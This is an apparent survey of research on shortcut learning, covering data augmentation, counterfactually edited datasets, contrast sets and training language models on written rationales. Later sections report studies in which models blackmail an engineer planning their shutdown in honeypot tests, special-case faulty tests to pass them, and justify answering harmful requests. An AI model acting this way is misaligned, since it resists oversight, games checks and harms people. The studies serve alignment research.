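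Rifai and colleagues compared adding noise with penalizing gradients on MNIST, applying both methods to all pixels. The test error was 1.82% with ordinary training, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with a gradient penalty. The last two results are about as close as the theory would suggest.

With cross-entropy, adding noise of variance s² to a feature with weight w creates a penalty of about ½s²p(1 − p)w² for a logistic model that gives the correct class probability p. This penalty is largest at the decision boundary, where the one that Ross and colleagues used is zero. It shrinks as the model becomes confident, so a little noise does little to weaken a shortcut that the model already relies on.

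The approximation fails when the noise reaches parts of the function that the derivatives at x do not describe. Consider again the steep function for the coloured patches,

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5))),

at a photograph with no patch (x = 0) and a target of 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.0000004. It actually rises by about 0.14, because roughly one noisy copy in six lands beyond x = 0.5, where the output climbs towards 1. In this case the failure is useful, since wide noise exposes a reliance that the gradient at the photograph conceals.

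### When an augmentation acts like an intervention

To remove a shortcut, an augmentation has to alter the feature that carries it. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe the situation with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

c → d → h_d → x
c → y → h_y → x

Here d is the environment, y the label and x the image. The environment affects the nuisance features h_d, the label affects the core features h_y, and c is a hidden cause of both the environment and the label. For the cows and camels, c could be the country where someone took the photograph, which influences both the landscape and the animal. The colour of the ground then predicts the animal although neither causes the other.

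One could break this link by moving cows to the desert or sand to the pasture. Ilse and colleagues call such a change an intervention, and give a condition under which augmentation can simulate it:

aug(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(do(h_d), h_y).

The function g stands for the process that produces an image from its features, and do(h_d) means setting the nuisance features at random, regardless of what usually causes them. Altering the image must therefore have the same effect as altering the nuisance features first and then producing the image. Changing the hue of a coloured digit meets this condition, but changing all the colours in a photograph of a cow meets it only roughly, because the cow's colour changes along with the grass's.

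Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose from a list of ten common augmentations:

1. Split the images from the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation, train a classifier on the altered images to predict which environment an image came from, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Choose the augmentation with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

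If the classifier cannot recognise the environment, the augmentation has presumably destroyed the nuisance features. The procedure needs no images from the test environment.

### Results on four datasets

One artificial dataset had five nuisance features and five core features. Adding strong noise to all five nuisance features made a linear regression as accurate as one that used only the core features. Noise on core features raised the error, but even with this imperfect augmentation, the regression beat ERM without augmentation as long as at least three nuisance features also had noise.

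The table gives test accuracies in percent for the three image datasets, averaged over the test environments. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the researchers tested on each style after training on the other three.

| Dataset | Augmentations chosen | ERM | With the chosen augmentations | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
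| Coloured MNIST | Hue, translation | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

On Coloured MNIST, the result is close to the 75% limit, slightly above the greyscale network's score and well above IRM's 66.9%. On PACS, accuracy rose most on sketches, from 54% to 72%. Sketches have no colour, so a network that relied on colour would do badly on them.

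The selection procedure deserves less credit than these accuracies suggest. On Coloured MNIST, the environment classifier was correct about 50% of the time under every augmentation. The two training environments differ only in how often colour matches the label. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, so even a classifier that read both perfectly would identify the environment only 52.5% of the time. The procedure chose hue, for which the classifier's accuracy was 50.0006%, and rejected rotation, for which it was 50.0024%.

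On PACS, the classifier still recognised the style at least 96% of the time under each augmentation. Rotation missed being selected by a small fraction of a percentage point, although Ilse and colleagues report that some augmentations, including rotation on PACS, drastically lower accuracy when used alone. The criterion measures only how much information about the environment an augmentation removes, so one that blanked out the image would get the best possible score. To prevent this, the researchers had to limit the strength of each augmentation by hand.

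### Transformations that remove the evidence

Ilse and colleagues write that rotation does not change the shape of a digit. This is false for the concept of a digit, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the MNIST test images, and if random rotation had made them indistinguishable, no network could have scored much above 90%. The network scored 95.9%, so it could still tell most of them apart, presumably from habits of handwriting such as a straighter tail on the 9.

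An augmentation can also do harm even when every label stays correct. A dog turned upside down is still a dog, but Ilse and colleagues suggest that networks use the fact that animals and people are usually upright. They conclude that being "label-preserving" is not enough for an augmentation. The designer has to decide whether orientation is a core feature or a shortcut, which depends on the pictures the model will have to classify.

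The range of a transformation also matters. Rotated MNIST has four environments, with digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. ERM scored 93% to 95% when the angle left out of training lay between two training angles, but only 75% to 80% when it lay outside them. Learning a few rotations therefore did not teach the network to handle rotation in general. After random rotations of up to 15° in either direction, a classifier could still identify the environment 93% of the time, compared with 52% after random rotations over the full circle.

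### Augmentations that leave the outcome unchanged

Using all ten augmentations at once was worse than using none on two of the three image datasets. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) still recommend using augmentations generously in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, as long as each one is outcome-invariant, meaning that it leaves the true relation between input and outcome unchanged. They prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, such augmentation never increases the error due to hidden common causes. It reduces that error only if it disturbs the spurious features.

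An example illustrates both parts of the result. Suppose Y = X₁ + C, where C is a hidden cause with variance 1, independent of X₁, and a second input X₂ equals C. ERM gives both inputs a weight of 1, although changing X₂ would not affect Y. If training adds noise of variance v to X₂, its weight falls to 1/(1 + v), which is 0.5 for v = 1 and 0.1 for v = 9. Adding noise to a third input unrelated to C would change nothing. Adding noise to X₁ would shrink its weight below the correct value of 1, but the theorem excludes this case because X₁ affects Y.

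The theorem and the experiments are compatible because some of the ten augmentations destroyed information that the networks needed. But a designer can't confirm from the training data that an augmentation is outcome-invariant, and Akbar and colleagues leave approximate invariance to later work.

### Excessive invariance

If a designer treats too many kinds of change as irrelevant, the model will ignore changes that should affect its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using networks that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to an image. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

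Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that turned one digit into another. People saw a different digit in 88% of the images the researchers edited by hand. The network's label matched people's on only 12% of these images, and on 60% of images altered by a program. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that should have changed the label. Among the models tested, those more resistant to small changes tended to mismatch people's labels more often on such images.

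A better measure of which changes are small would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Suppose a distance always puts two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Copying the label of the nearest labelled example would then classify any image correctly. Similarly, if a designer had a set of transformations that could turn any 3 into any other 3 but never into another digit, one labelled 3 would be enough to define the class. In practice, designers can list only some of the harmless changes, and the model has to learn the rest of the concept from the labels.

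Networks can also become too invariant without any such training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could alter the content that determines the class of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss.

### Generated images

Many shortcuts cannot be varied by a simple transformation of the image. For example, hospitals often take X-rays at the bedside when patients are too ill to stand, so a classifier can use the bedside view as a sign of disease. No rotation or colour change turns a bedside X-ray into one of the same patient standing up.

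In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to make such changes. The generator takes an X-ray and its recorded view, sex, age and effusion status (whether there is fluid around the lungs), and infers a noise pattern that would reproduce the image. It then changes the view and produces a new image from the same noise, which should preserve the patient's anatomy.

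Such images can reveal that a medical classifier relies on a shortcut and can help to reduce that reliance, as Xing and colleagues report.

This works only if the generator changes nothing else that matters. Xing and colleagues checked the altered images with separate classifiers, which recognised the new view 99.6% of the time and the patient's original sex 94.8% of the time, but the original effusion status only 72.6% of the time. Some of these errors may be the classifiers' own. But if the generator sometimes adds or removes fluid, training on its images with the old labels teaches the model the wrong concept.

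*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) builds the distinction between harmless and meaningful changes into a consistency penalty. It changes images only in ways that correspond to interventions in a causal diagram. If a disease leads doctors to fit a chest drain, removing the drain from the image should leave the predicted disease unchanged, while removing the disease should change the prediction about the drain. How well the penalty works depends on the accuracy of the diagram, which someone has to supply.

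All of these methods require the designer to know the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier to look for it. A generator alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the core feature has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. In one example, the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women. Altering a picture of a blond woman until the classifier no longer predicted "blond" sometimes produced a picture of a blond man. The teacher could recognise the classifier's mistake because the hair was still blond.

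Bender and colleagues report better results than rival methods on five datasets, without having to specify the shortcuts. They choose among the retrained classifiers by the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts, which avoids relying on validation labels that the shortcut also predicts. Checking thousands of images is hard for people, so the researchers also propose artificial teachers, such as a classifier trained on data without the shortcut.

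## Reviews rewritten by people: stating what must change the answer

Label-preserving transformations teach a model only which changes to ignore. A counterfactual edit changes the correct label, so at least part of the edit must matter. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to make such edits to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. Each rewritten review supports the opposite label. Zaidan and colleagues had earlier deleted highlighted phrases from reviews, which only weakens the evidence for the original label.

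### Instructions and data

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each had to revise a review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers kept one acceptable revision for each of 2,440 reviews. They used 1,707 of these pairs of original and revised reviews for training and 488 for testing.

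The second task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. The original pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset whose premises describe photographs. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Workers edited the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, so each original pair had four edited versions. The training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

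An edit took about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence, and paid $0.65. The whole collection cost $10,778.

### Accuracy on original and edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model, and the table gives accuracies in percent for two of them, a linear support vector machine and the pretrained transformer BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original tests | Linear, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
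|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, 3,414 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. Training it on eleven times as much original data raised its accuracy on edited reviews by only ten points, while adding 1,707 edited reviews raised it by 36 points. BERT trained only on original reviews lost much less accuracy on the edited ones, so it had less room to improve.

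The edited test reviews came from the same pool of workers as the edited training reviews, so a model could do well on them partly by learning how these workers write. Text from other sources is a better check, and Kaushik and colleagues tested all five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the combined data did better than models trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by four to five points for BERT.

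### How a pair cancels a shared word

A linear model with three words is enough to explain the improvement. The weights of the words in a review should add up to 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the only training review is "dreadful horror", which is negative. The smallest weights that fit it (those with the lowest sum of squares) are −0.5 for each word, so the word "horror" lowers the score of any review that contains it by 0.5.

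A worker then rewrites the review as "superb horror". The weights have to satisfy

w(dreadful) + w(horror) = −1
w(superb) + w(horror) = 1.

If w(horror) is h, the other two weights are −1 − h and 1 − h, and the sum of squares is

h² + (1 + h)² + (1 − h)² = 3h² + 2.

This is smallest when h = 0. "Dreadful" gets −1, "superb" gets 1 and "horror" gets nothing.

The same thing happens across a dataset. If 80 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative, and workers rewrite all 100 to reverse their sentiment without touching that word, the resulting 200 reviews are half positive and half negative. This works even if nobody has noticed that "horror" is a shortcut. In the real data, "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors for linear models trained on either the original or the edited reviews, but they stopped being predictive in models trained on both.

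### Sentence pairs

The best-known shortcut in SNLI comes from the habits of the workers who wrote the original hypotheses, such as using "nobody" for contradictions. A model that never saw the premises still got 69% of the original test pairs right. On pairs with an edited premise, it got only 15% right, because the unchanged hypothesis still contained cues to the old label. Always choosing the most common label would have got 35% right.

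The next table gives BERT's accuracy in percent when it could read both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original tests | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,664 edited | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both, about 8,300 in all | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| About 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| About 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

On edited premises, training on 8,300 pairs that included edits worked better than training on half a million pairs without them. But when the training sets were the same size, including edits lowered the score on the original test by four points. These results also don't include a test on sentence pairs from another source, the kind of test that gave the strongest evidence for the edited reviews.

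### The same money spent on ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text, on the 8,300 combined pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset that draws on ten sources of text. Over 20 training runs for each dataset, RoBERTa did better when trained on the combined pairs than on the originals alone, but no better than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

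Earlier work found that workers take about as long to edit an inference example as to write a new one, so two sets of equal size take roughly the same effort to produce. Edited copies also add less new language. The combined set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the ordinary set contained 60,200.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied the cost of editing questions compared with writing new ones, using yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. If an edited question costs r times as much as a new one, a group of one new question and three edits costs as much as 1 + 3r new questions. When r is 1/3, a budget that would pay for 1,500 new questions pays for 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. When r is 1, it pays for 375 groups, or 1,500 questions, the same number as without editing.

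When r was 0.6 or below, edited questions were a better use of the budget than new ones. At r = 0.6, they raised accuracy by 9% on questions that experts had edited and by 4.5% on questions from another dataset. When edited and new questions cost the same, the edits made no difference on two of the three test sets, so much of their benefit may come from buying more questions with the same budget. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but the $0.60 they assumed for a new one is an estimate of the usual price.

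### Edits that leave core features alone

The cancellation that removes "horror" applies to every word the editor leaves unchanged, including words that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. To contradict the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", a worker can change "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears under both labels, so a simple word-counting model gives it no weight. That model will miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three" instead.

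They analysed the problem in a linear model, which can be reduced to two core features and a shortcut. The label y is 1 or −1. Given the label, the first core feature has mean √a × y, the second has mean √(1 − a) × y, and the shortcut has mean y, each with variance 1. The number a is the first feature's share of the core signal. An edit moves a feature to where it would typically be under the opposite label. In the test data, the shortcut is pure noise.

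| Training data | Weight, first core feature | Weight, second core feature | Weight, shortcut | Mean squared error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | √a/3 | √(1 − a)/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Edits to both core features | √a/2 | √(1 − a)/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Edits to the first only | √a/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 | 1/(1 + a) |

Complete edits eliminate the shortcut and keep both core features. Incomplete edits eliminate the shortcut and the second core feature together, since neither changes when the label does. If the edited feature carries a quarter of the signal, the error is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is worse than the 0.67 without any edits. The two are equal at a = 0.5. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.767, but their own assumptions lead to 0.5.)

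How much this matters depends on the test. If the shortcut reverses instead of turning into noise, the error rises to 1.22 without edits but never exceeds 1 with incomplete edits, so even very narrow edits would be an improvement.

Joshi and He looked for the effect in real data by sorting the SNLI edits by type and training RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column of the table gives accuracy in percent on one type of edit, averaged over five runs.

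| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swapped | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with the others, hurt accuracy the least. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on swapped words beat the baseline on every type of edit. The edits made up only 683 of BoolQ's 9,427 training examples, though, so the model could still learn from the ordinary questions what the edits didn't cover.

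When Joshi and He held the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. With all types included, edited data gave higher accuracy than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples and lower accuracy beyond that, which fits the result of Huang and colleagues at 8,300. The edits were also less useful for models with better pretraining. They made no clear difference to BERT (60.2% on MNLI, against 59.7% for ordinary pairs) and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

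The edits also strengthened an old shortcut, which is to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so negation words appeared with contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On real MNLI pairs where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar drop after adding the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. Pairing protects against shortcuts based on words that editors leave unchanged, but the model is still fully exposed to patterns in the words they insert.

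The phrases that people edited do contain core features, but too few of them. According to Joshi and He, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a follow-up by Kaushik and other researchers, found that adding noise to the edited phrases hurt models more than adding noise elsewhere.

### Contrast sets

A narrow set of edits does less harm in test data than in training data, because the model doesn't learn from test data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the makers of a dataset make small edits to some of its test examples, usually changing the label. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which it gets every example right.

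The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were then at or near the state of the art. Scores were 5 to 26 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. Researchers who had not written the edited reviews scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, which suggests that the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

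The worst failure among the familiar tasks was in parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". If the phrase is "with great urgency" instead, it modifies "demanded". A parser that scored above 95% on a standard benchmark got both versions right in only 17% of such sets. It had apparently learned which of the two words usually goes with "with", and made little use of the words that followed.

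Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against training on edits produced in the same way as the test, because models could exploit new patterns in the edits. They also point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out.

### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits cheap, so the cost comparison no longer applies, but the edits must still be varied and must actually change the label. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to rewrite one phrase of an SNLI premise at a time. It discarded edits that relied on common negation words, then kept those that greatly raised the probability a second model assigned to the new label. Human judges agreed with the intended label for 83.1% of the resulting examples, compared with 82.6% of the edits that Kaushik and colleagues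 had collected from people. The GPT-3 edits were also much less repetitive, scoring 0.23 on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 0.79 for the human edits. Models trained with about 75,000 such examples gained an average of six points on tests of robustness and two on data from other sources.

Without a filter, the labels are less reliable. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on equal amounts of data, with edits from people or from one of three programs. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results on unfamiliar datasets, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. The two weaker programs often changed too little. One turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist but entered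 the training data labelled as harmless.

More recent work either avoids small edits or adds safeguards to them. *CoBA* (2025) describes a method that breaks a text into short statements, alters them and writes a new text from them. This method beat minimal edits in most comparisons. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding machine-written edits in several languages generally improved accuracy on human-written edits in a topic-classification task.

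Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed the edits at known shortcuts. The phrase "nobody is" appears in 1,784 SNLI hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. He left these hypotheses unchanged and had gpt-5-mini rewrite the premises until the label changed, accepting an edit only if two language models approved it. Fine-tuning a small network on these pairs raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, resampled on each pass through the data, kept the gain in consistency and brought accuracy back to 88.4%.

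The test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, a practice Gardner and colleagues had warned against. None of the edits had "neutral" as its new label, so a network could also improve on this test just by choosing "neutral" less often. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning about the premises.

Machine-written edits can also show which shortcuts a model uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and kept those that correlated with a particular label in MNLI. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had been relying on the pattern. Nine of ten patterns passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same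 data. They then used the confirmed patterns to select balanced examples for retraining, which raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test for models that mistake shared words for entailment. For classifiers that label reviews positive or negative, no pattern passed, and retraining on balanced examples did not help.

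## Language models: training on written reasons, matched prompts and internal concepts

A language model writes text, so its training examples can include the reasons for an answer. A classifier returns only a label, so designers have to constrain its reasons indirectly, through its inputs, gradients or environments. Designers can also train a language model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt, or limit what training can change inside the network. Each of these methods can change the text a model writes without changing the process that produces its answers.

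### Putting the reason in the training text

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the designer wants. In rationale fine-tuning, each example contains a question x, a written rationale r and an answer y, and training maximises

log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r).

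The first term measures how well the model predicts the rationale, and the second how well it predicts the answer given the question and the rationale. Neither term requires the answer to depend on the rationale. If a shortcut in the question predicts the answer, the model can learn to write a good rationale and still use the shortcut to answer, much as a classifier with guided attention can attend to "enchanting" and still base its prediction on "Paris".

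Written reasons can still change what a model does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on honeypots, fictional situations that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model acted unethically 22% of the time, averaged over three honeypots.

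The researchers generated many similar situations and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved well in all of these transcripts too, but more often discussed its ethics and values instead of simply passing over the unethical option. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

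The actions were equally good in both datasets, so they can't explain the difference. Dataset size doesn't explain it either, since the researchers got similar results when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. The reasons may not explain all of it, because the extra instructions changed the whole response and could also have made it more careful or better written.

A further experiment trained the model on reasons given in a different kind of situation, where a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which had reduced the rate to about 1%. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, the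 rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment. This matters because a low score on honeypots can be misleading after training on honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such data, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

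### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Written reasoning can also teach a model something that the final answers do not. *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with short programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it cheated 28% of the time.

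They kept only responses with honest programs, removed the instruction from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, fine-tuning on honest programs made the model cheat less.

The reasoning that preceded the programs probably explains this. Half of these texts mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. This reasoning responds to the user's request when the prompt contains the instruction. Otherwise, the model learns to think about passing the tests without being asked, which can lead it to cheat on other problems.

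The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the dataset contained only 146 examples and the researchers did not run the obvious comparison of training on the programs alone. They did train other OpenAI models on the same responses. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than when the instruction stayed in the training prompts, so the effect does not depend on a quirk in GPT-4o-mini's writing that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up.

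### When rationales improve accuracy

On ordinary tasks, training on rationales is as likely to hurt accuracy as to help it. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 18 tasks, using either answers alone or answers preceded by a rationale. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Adding rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

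Hard tasks benefited most. The researchers fitted a line to the results, and by that line rationales stop helping once a model trained on answers alone gets about 84% right. (The formula as printed lacks the minus sign that their graph requires.)

Rationales had a more consistent effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. A model that gives the same answer all ten times but is right on half the questions has a gap of 50 percentage points. Rationales reduced the damage that fine-tuning does to calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average gap was 51 points after training on answers alone and 6 points after training with rationales.

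A model trained this way also writes a rationale each time it answers. On a maths problem, this lets it work out intermediate results, so a gain in accuracy may come from the extra steps rather than a better grasp of the concept. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, separated these two effects by also testing models that had learned from rationales but answered without writing one. They used Chinese datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting an author's stance. The table gives average scores in percent on five tasks for three model sizes, in billions of parameters.

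| Training | Written at test time | 0.5 | 7 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Answer | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale before the answer | Rationale, then answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rationale after the answer | Answer | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Rationales and answers as separate examples, one loss | Answer | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Rationales and answers as separate examples, two losses | Answer | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

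Only the last method beat training on answers alone at every size. The usual loss averages over all tokens, so if an answer has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the answer gets 2% of the weight. Calculating the two losses separately and adding them gives the answer as much weight as the rationale.

Shi and colleagues also trained models on every task except the one used for testing. The smallest model scored 39% on reading comprehension after learning from rationales, compared with 28% after learning from answers alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% and 80.8%, respectively. The models wrote only the answer in these tests, so training on rationales must have changed more than the text they write. But each figure comes from a single run, and the benefit for the larger model was under one point on three of the four tasks.

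### Keeping the answers and removing the reasoning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, compared models trained on two versions of the same 20,480 maths solutions. One version had long reasoning, including false starts and checks, followed by a summary and the answer, while the other had only the summary and answer. They also trained models on reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The table gives Qwen3-14B's percentage accuracy on competition maths, programming and graduate-level science.

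| Training data | Maths (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths, summaries and answers | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Maths, with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training a model on long reasoning about an arithmetic game improved its competition maths more than training it on real maths solutions without long reasoning. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model had learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The model also wrote long reasoning during the tests, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it would have improved without doing so.

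Whether the procedures transferred depended on the model and the length of training. Weaker models wrote longer responses with little or no gain in accuracy, which suggests they had copied only the form of the reasoning. In stronger models, accuracy outside maths often fell early in training before rising above its starting point, so a researcher who stopped too soon would have concluded that the reasoning did not transfer.

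Training also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, and this increase was much larger with the long reasoning than without it. Some models justified complying in their reasoning, for example by claiming that the answer was for educational purposes. The training data contained only maths, but a model that learns to look for ways around obstacles in maths problems can also look for ways around a refusal.

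None of these results shows that rationales steer a model away from shortcuts. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned 704 models to give a label and an explanation for pairs of texts, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. Models with more accurate labels tended to write better explanations, but this correlation could arise because some models are better at both. Yang and colleagues also cite Alexis Ross and others (2022), who found that learning to explain made models more robust to spurious cues when there was little training data.

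### Whether the stated reason drives the answer

A written reason is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. One can test this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the reason implies. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question that includes the line "Hint: A", but answers B without the hint. A written reason for answering A that refers only to the subject matter is then unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

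A model's explanation of its answer carries some information about how it would answer altered versions of the question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other models predict those answers with or without reading the explanation. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model acted against its own explanation when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

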